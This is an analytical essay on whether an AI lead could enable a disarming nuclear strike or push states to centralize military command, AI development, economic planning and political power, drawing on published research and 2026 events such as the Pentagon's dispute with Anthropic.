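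They also point out that the countermeasures are crude. The defender can build decoys, drive faster or put netting over the road. By Pimpale's own account, metal mesh fine enough to block radar, with cloth on top to block cameras, would take weeks or months to put up. The attacker could then launch satellites that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender could seal the tunnels formed by the netting and clean the air inside. The defender would then have turned a cheap force that could hide anywhere into an expensive one in known tunnels. That would be a real gain for the attacker, but many of the missiles would still survive.

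Silos do not move, so destroying them depends mostly on accuracy. A missile that typically lands within 50 metres could destroy one with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. Smaller explosions spread much less fallout. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads would kill 2 to 15 million people. Pimpale thinks very accurate weapons could reduce the death toll to tens of thousands.

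The prospect of a clean strike might matter most to the attacker's own leaders. In the 1950s, when some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could retaliate in strength, President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A later president might have fewer qualms about a strike that looked clean, but would still need to believe it would work.

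An attacker could also have too few warheads. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a disarming strike on Russia would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now has about 1,700 deployed. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but an attacker also worried about China would have to keep some warheads in reserve.

### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country, and each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. To be 99% sure of stopping one warhead, it would have to fire six, so 44 would be enough for seven warheads. Pimpale's figures imply that a single submarine can carry 80 to 160 warheads, and Winter-Levy puts the maximum at about 200.

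Most of Pimpale's optimism about missile defence depends on AI making production extremely cheap. He thinks AI could cut the price of an interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and he also proposes putting 100,000 small interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and still stop only North Korea's missiles. The two systems are different, but that can't fully explain a 175-fold gap in cost.

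Even cheap interceptors have to distinguish warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. A defence that learns to recognize decoys needs data that the other side has a strong incentive to falsify. Interceptors in orbit are also spread around the Earth, so a submarine that fires ten missiles from one place can use up those within reach. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle nuclear weapons in, much as criminals smuggle drugs, instead of using missiles.

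### How many warheads would survive

Even a strike that destroyed 95 or 99% of an arsenal would leave the attacker exposed to retaliation. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and might have 1,000 by 2030. Russia has about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. The last column below shows how many warheads would get through if a missile defence also stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads.

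| Arsenal | Warheads | Left after a 95% effective strike | Left after a 99% effective strike | Arriving after a 99% strike and a 90% defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 600 | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| China, 2030 (forecast) | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Russia | 1,700 | 85 | 17 | 1.7 |

The last column gives averages. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others, an attacker with that much success against China's 2025 arsenal would still have about a 45% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion at home. The chance would be about 82% against Russia's arsenal.

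Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, so the attacker's risk depends on whether whole submarines survive. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of eight would have a 92% chance of destroying them all. In the other 8% of cases, at least one submarine would survive with dozens of warheads and a crew with nothing left to protect by holding back.

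The attacker also could not rehearse destroying another country's entire arsenal in an hour, although its navy could practise finding its own submarines. If an AI system reported that it had located every weapon, the president would have to decide whether to believe it. Kreps and colleagues include Fearon's argument that better AI would not remove this doubt, because nobody has data on such attacks to check its forecasts against. Cutting the defender's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the crew what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

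### What would settle the disagreement

Pimpale and his critics agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Pimpale writes that the deciding factor is how fast the attacker can deploy its systems compared with how fast the defender can adapt. Winter-Levy says nearly the same thing, and concedes that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods before a defender catches up.

They differ over how long such a period could last, which depends partly on secrecy. Everybody would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit, but a country might use AI to get much more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already has without its rival finding out. Pimpale also suggests that the United States could secretly convert communications satellites such as Starlink to help detect submarines. Pimpale's case is much stronger if the attacker can do most of the work in secret.

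They also disagree about how much damage an attacker would accept. Many academics think a 90% effective strike is hardly better than none, because retaliation with the remaining 10% of the weapons would be catastrophic. American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as worth paying for. Better AI will not settle that question, and how much damage a leader would accept would depend heavily on what was at stake.

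Evidence for Pimpale's view could appear well before a war. The price of an interceptor might fall from tens of millions of dollars to a few million, or a country might build a large radar network in one year instead of five. It would be stronger evidence if a navy found it could track its own submarines continuously, though the navy would probably keep that secret. Without such signs, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument, because a lead of months is too short to build what a disarming strike needs and many of the countermeasures are cheap.

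Even a failed attempt could do a lot of harm. A government that feared for its missiles might keep its launchers on the road or prepare to fire at the first warning, and warning systems have been badly wrong. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser was about a minute from waking him to report hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles when the adviser learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. A government that feared an AI-enabled attack on its communications might also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, which would make military command less centralized.

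### States without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons protect a state from invasion much better than they protect its interests elsewhere. Winter-Levy describes disputes between nuclear states as contests of nerve, in which the side that cares more about the outcome often beats the side with more weapons or money. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia on the matters Russians care about most. North Korea is a more extreme case. Fearon argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, it would be nearly helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it.

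Most states have no nuclear weapons, and many of them have no ally that would use nuclear weapons to defend them. For these states the balance of armies and economies still matters, and a large lead in AI could be decisive against them even if nobody can find nuclear-armed submarines. Weisiger expects the gap to widen between armed forces that use AI well and those that do not. An attacker might overwhelm a weak army with drones that react faster than people can. The attacker would still have to replace its drones constantly, because the defender would shoot down many and learn to jam others.

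Winning battles with AI might not be enough to control a country. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but failed in both countries to keep the government it wanted in power. An occupier with AI surveillance and armed robots might do better, particularly if it cared little about how many people it killed, so those two wars are weaker evidence against a decisive AI lead than they seem.

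A nuclear ally's promise of protection deters an attacker only if the attacker thinks the ally would risk its own cities. An AI lead could weaken that belief even if it fell well short of making a disarming strike possible. For example, an attacker whose missile defence could stop a small retaliation but not a large one might bet that the ally would not start a large nuclear war over somebody else's territory.

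A state without that protection could try to build its own bomb, but a rival might attack before the bomb was finished. Centralizing would probably help such a state much less. Mongolia, for example, could put all its programmers in one national project and still depend on AI models trained in China or the United States.

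## How much of AI's advantage depends on centralizing

Mongolia's problem would be a shortage of AI, which a stronger central government could do little to fix. For states with plenty of AI, its competitive advantage is a reason to use it, but however large that advantage becomes, it is a reason to centralize only if they would lose much of it by keeping their current institutions.

Suppose AI triples a state's power and centralizing adds another 10%. If the state cannot use AI without centralizing, it has to take both or neither, so k is 3 × 1.1, or 3.3. In the running example, with a 10% chance of a serious contest, centralizing is worthwhile if k exceeds 2.33 when m is 1, or 1.33 when m is 3, so a k of 3.3 is enough in both cases. But if the state can use AI within its existing institutions, its power triples either way, and k is only the 1.1 from centralizing, which is below both thresholds.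 The expected benefit of centralizing is then 0.24 if m is 1 and 0.71 if m is 3, less than the cost of 2.

A state may be able to use AI without centralizing but get less out of it, perhaps because its courts limit what the police can record or its legislature takes two years to approve a new weapon. With the numbers above, when m is 1, refusing to centralize makes sense if the state keeps at least 43% of the power it would have after centralizing, which is a power of 1.41. When m is 3, it has to keep at least 75%, or 2.49. A state without AI has a power of 1 and a state that gets AI's full benefit has 3, so the state has to capture about a fifth of the benefit when m is 1 and about three-quarters when m is 3.

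Nobody has measured the margin directly, and the arguments about it differ for each kind of centralization.

### Military command

AI could let a small staff do what has always taken many layers of officers. Sensors would report to one system, which would propose a plan, and thousands of drones would carry it out within minutes. No officers in between could delay or refuse the order. Letting the weapons fire without a person approving each shot would save a few more seconds, which may be all the time there is to stop an incoming missile.

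But removing human approval doesn't require centralizing decisions, since a drone can pick its own target at the front. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to centralize most economic decisions, but note that local control can still be valuable in combat because signals take time to travel and links can fail. A question and answer sent through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up take about half a second. One of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds flies 70 or 80 metres in that time, so a headquarters that steered every interceptor by satellite would often miss.

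Senior commanders would still gain another kind of control, because whoever writes the software sets the rules for every drone at once. An elected government can set those rules too. Since 1980 the US Navy has had the Phalanx, an automatic gun that can shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. The Navy still depends on Congress for its budget.

Weapons that run the same software can also make the same mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A soldier's mistake like that usually affects one weapon, but a software error could affect thousands on the same day. Suppose central control makes an army 10% more powerful, but the army loses half of that increased power if the enemy disables the central system. Central control then raises the army's average power only if the chance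 of that happening is below about 18%.

In 1940, Britain's Fighter Command combined central information with local decisions. AI should make this easier because it can give every unit the same picture of the battlefield. The margin from centralizing command is therefore probably close to 1, and it may be below 1 for an army whose enemy is good at jamming. Missile defence is a likely exception. If ten interceptors each picked one of ten missiles at random, three or four missiles would go untargeted on average. A single system that assigned the targets would avoid this, but democracies can use such a system as easily as dictatorships can.

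### AI development

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. If five companies each train one, their country pays for roughly the same thing five times. A single national project could use all of their chips to train one model.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) takes the argument much further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Companies today eventually stop growing because the people in them want different things. Managers have to monitor their staff, departments hide information from each other, and these problems grow faster than the number of people. Copies of one AI that all followed the chief executive's wishes would have almost none of these problems, so a company staffed by them could keep growing. Dai thinks some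 countries may see this and put all their productive resources under one AGI. They could then out-compete any country that refused, unless it had some other advantage.

This is probably the most direct argument that AI would compel centralization, but it combines two gains. A company that replaces its staff with copies of one AI saves on internal coordination even in a market economy. Only the further gain from merging companies requires a national monopoly. According to Dai, one benefit of merging is that monopolies can sell to each other at the cost of production. Economists disagree about how much that is worth. Arnold Harberger estimated in 1954 that monopoly pricing cost the United States about 0.1% of its income, while David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimated in 2020 that eliminating the distortions from companies' markups would raise productivity by about 15%. Even the larger estimate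 implies a margin of only 1.15.

For AI research, the main gain from a merger would be more chips in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If five equal companies merged, the new project would have five times as many chips as each had alone, a one-time gain about equal to one more year of growth. This could still matter a lot if AI came to do most AI research, because five times the chips would run five times as many automated researchers.

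Competition also attracts investment. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. If five companies had split the American share equally, each would have had as much of this computing power as a single project that combined all of China's. American restrictions on chip sales to China account for part of the gap between the two countries.

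Several laboratories can also try different approaches. If each approach has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough, five independent approaches have a 67% chance of producing at least one. A national project could fund all five, but Frey thinks planners are bad at such exploration. He contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled city for electronics. In his account, American antitrust policy helped new companies by opening markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated.

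Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. He argued in 2025 that making language models bigger was not enough, because after growing 10,000-fold they still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But developers achieved this partly with new methods, such as the one behind o1, so the score does not show that size alone was enough.

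A country can also have very large AI companies without a state project. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Merging three equal companies would gain only the equivalent of about nine months' growth in computing power. The United States therefore already has much of the benefit of scale, and a national project would add less there than in a country with hundreds of small laboratories.

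### How governments get AI from companies

A government that leaves AI to companies has to persuade or compel them to build what it needs. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that if the government restricts companies with rules or does the work itself, it gains control but loses some of their expertise. They expect its choice between control and expertise to depend on how fast the technology is changing and how severe its rivalry with other states is.

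| Technological change | Rivalry | Expected approach | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own resources with those of companies |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | Relies on voluntary guidelines |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralized capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Buys from companies under strict, binding rules |

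Rivalry alone pushes a government to bring the work inside the state. But if the technology is also changing fast, the government needs the companies' expertise, so it keeps buying from them under strict rules. Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has tried all four approaches to autonomous weapons. They expect this switching to continue because every approach leaves officials dissatisfied.

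Ukraine has left many choices to its soldiers. Hundreds of companies make drones, and units can buy some of them directly. Under a scheme that Ukraine expanded in 2025, a unit earns points by filming the targets it destroys and spends them in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. A destroyed tank earned 40 points that year. Officials in Kyiv check the videos and set the points, so they can change soldiers' priorities without giving orders. Manufacturers quickly learn which models work because units stop buying the others. However, the army ends up with many incompatible models, and a unit may chase points when another target matters more.

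Russia has relied more on central direction than Ukraine has, and it was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a central organization that tests drones, trains crews and attacks Ukrainian supply routes, and Ukrainian soldiers came to regard it as a serious threat. Central direction evidently helps an army spread a good method quickly, but neither country's way of buying drones has given it a lasting lead.

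Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the government speeds the flow of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. Segal thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command and that its stable relationship with technology companies is an advantage over the United States. But the party has not merged those companies into one project. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax compete with each other, and Frey argues that the most innovative Chinese companies tend to be those without strong political connections. He also thinks the government is slowing innovation by favouring loyal companies, and that officials trying to meet patent targets have produced many low-value patents. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, so political control has not crippled the industry, but it is unknown whether the industry would have done better without it.

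The American government had more trouble with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it.

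In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, though other federal agencies can still buy it. That summer, a California judge had found in a separate case that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

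In November, the Trump administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

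Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the designation could weaken national security. They mentioned the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos and warned that other companies might avoid building in safeguards. They were arguing for one side of a lawsuit, but the harm they describe is what Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts, since the Pentagon lost one of its best suppliers in gaining control over them.

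The dispute is weak evidence that foreign competition forces a government to take control of its AI companies. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for the uses Anthropic allowed and looked for another supplier for the rest. It could give up Claude fairly easily because other American companies sell similar models. A country with one national project wouldn't risk a supplier's refusal, but it would have no replacement if the project fell behind.

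### Economic planning

In the 1930s economists such as Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could know enough. A shipper knows which lorries are half empty today, and a shopkeeper knows what the regular customers like. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and it soon goes out of date.

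Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's reply because it turns more local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and because it can process far more data than a committee can. Their model is a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café, for example. No contract can cover everything, so people's effort depends on what they expect to get when they divide the profits later. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if she quarrels with headquarters, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

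Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.5 for central ownership to be better. If the manager could get only a tenth, a factor of 1.3 is enough. But if the manager's knowledge cannot be passed on, central ownership is always worse in this model, because headquarters owns the assets without knowing how to use them.

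Centralizing requires a larger gain from coordination, λ, when headquarters cannot keep track of everything. If headquarters can follow only 20 of 100 cafés and α is 0.1, the required λ is about 5.5. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, the required λ falls to 1.1.

λ measures the value of effort within one company, not the power of a state, so none of these figures is a margin from centralizing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is about companies too. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. Single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. But Walmart had to compete for customers and could see what its rivals charged. Its success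 is good evidence that information technology helps large companies centralize, but much weaker evidence that a state could replace the market.

AI could also help small businesses do without a headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supplies. AI could give that knowledge to an independent owner. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also expects access to AI to be wide, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move away from the centre, but they think the gains from coordination would still favour centralizing when activities depend heavily on each other.

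Some knowledge may never become data. Daron Acemoglu's Khaleej Times column *would ai enabled communism work* quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics." For example, nobody can record how well a new product sells until somebody tries to sell it. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity so that next year's targets would be easier, and a better computer would only have processed their false reports faster. Dai's proposal would solve that problem by replacing the managers with AIs that share the planner's aims, but the planner would still not know which inventions to try.

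Japan's experience suggests that coordination is more useful for improving known processes than for developing new technology. According to Frey, Japan's car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of its industrial research went into improving processes. He thinks this focus helps explain why Japan fell behind once software became more important. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to have advantages in periods of turbulence and innovation. The uses of AI are still changing quickly, so the margin from economic planning is probably below 1 now. It could rise above 1 once people have worked out how best to use AI.

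### Political power

Garfinkel's argument about automation concerns centralization that rulers choose. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) applies similar reasoning to competition between states. He agrees with Dafoe that automation could make democracies lose their advantage, and notes that most European laws for universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed mass armies. He thinks AI could also help autocrats process information and protect themselves from coups.

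But AI could erase democracies' advantage without putting them at a disadvantage. Von Knebel cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues finding that output per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. If power is proportional to output and the effect works in reverse, a democracy that centralized would keep only about 83% of its power. AI that cancelled that loss would bring the margin up to 1, where there is no pressure to centralize. To bring the margin to 1.33, AI would have to make centralized states 1.6 times as effective as they are now, relative to democracies, and to bring it to 2.33, 2.8 times as effective.

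The research Beckley cites on rulers who fear their own officers also counts against centralizing political power. *The Dictator's Army*, a 2015 book by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, compares armies in the Vietnam War and the Iran–Iraq War. South Vietnam's leaders feared a coup, so they promoted loyal officers and tightly controlled command. Most of their units fought badly despite American equipment. North Vietnam was also a dictatorship, but its leaders had less reason to fear a coup and could let officers train hard and use their initiative. Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls over part of Iraq's army in 1986, after years of serious failures, and those units fought much better in 1988.

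Autonomous weapons could remove this handicap, because a ruler who needs fewer officers has fewer potential plotters. But anyone who controlled the software could turn the weapons against the ruler. To prevent this, the ruler might choose programmers for their loyalty, much as South Vietnam chose its officers, and get worse software.

In a 2022 essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. Democratic leaders hear about their mistakes from voters and journalists. An autocrat who has silenced both may rely on AI instead, but people who know the government is watching hide what they think, and officials adjust the figures they report. A system trained on such data will tend to confirm what the ruler already believes. Von Knebel expects AI to improve autocrats' information. He is probably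 right about things that cameras and payment records capture directly, such as where people go, but Farrell and his co-authors are more convincing about things people have a reason to lie about.

The best evidence that autocracy can help an AI industry comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial-recognition software. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

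Beraja and colleagues found that after unrest in an area, the local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition software, mostly in the following quarter. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, they used local weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with buying software, and got similar results. They also found that weather favouring protests led to less unrest in places where security agencies had already bought more of the software than elsewhere. Software bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the security agencies' software probably reduced the unrest.

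The companies gained as well. Two years after its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 48.6% more software, including products for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

The study is careful, but it compares companies within China, so it does not measure how much an autocracy gains over a democracy. Only 14% of the companies received a security contract. If those companies were of average size and each gained 48.6%, the industry's total output would have risen by about 7%. Democracies can also support their companies with contracts, and Beraja and colleagues give American military research as an example. Democracies would find it harder to match the surveillance data that Chinese companies may get with their contracts. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly minor inventions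 and do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI.

### Where the margin looks largest

AI development probably has the largest margin of the four kinds, because chips are scarce and a merged project would have more of them. To use invented numbers, suppose AI has taken over most AI research and merging a country's laboratories multiplies its power by 1.3. Suppose, generously, that centralizing military command, economic planning and political power adds 5% each. The gains multiply, so a state that did all four would have a margin of about 1.5. That would justify a cost of 2 when m is 3, but not when m is 1.

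But most of that gain comes from AI development, and a state could merge its laboratories without abolishing its legislature. If the loss from merging the laboratories were only 0.5, a margin of 1.22 would justify the merger even with m at 1. Centralizing political power for a margin of 1.05 would bring an expected benefit of only 0.12 with m at 1, or 0.37 with m at 3, and few citizens would give up their legislature for a benefit that small.

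A national AI project may be harder to keep separate from political power than the atomic bomb was. The physicists who built the bomb could not use it to collect taxes or police the streets, but the head of a national AI project might control software that did both. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals and senior officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace those people. If a country merged its laboratories because a rival had done so, the people running the project might then take control of the legislature.
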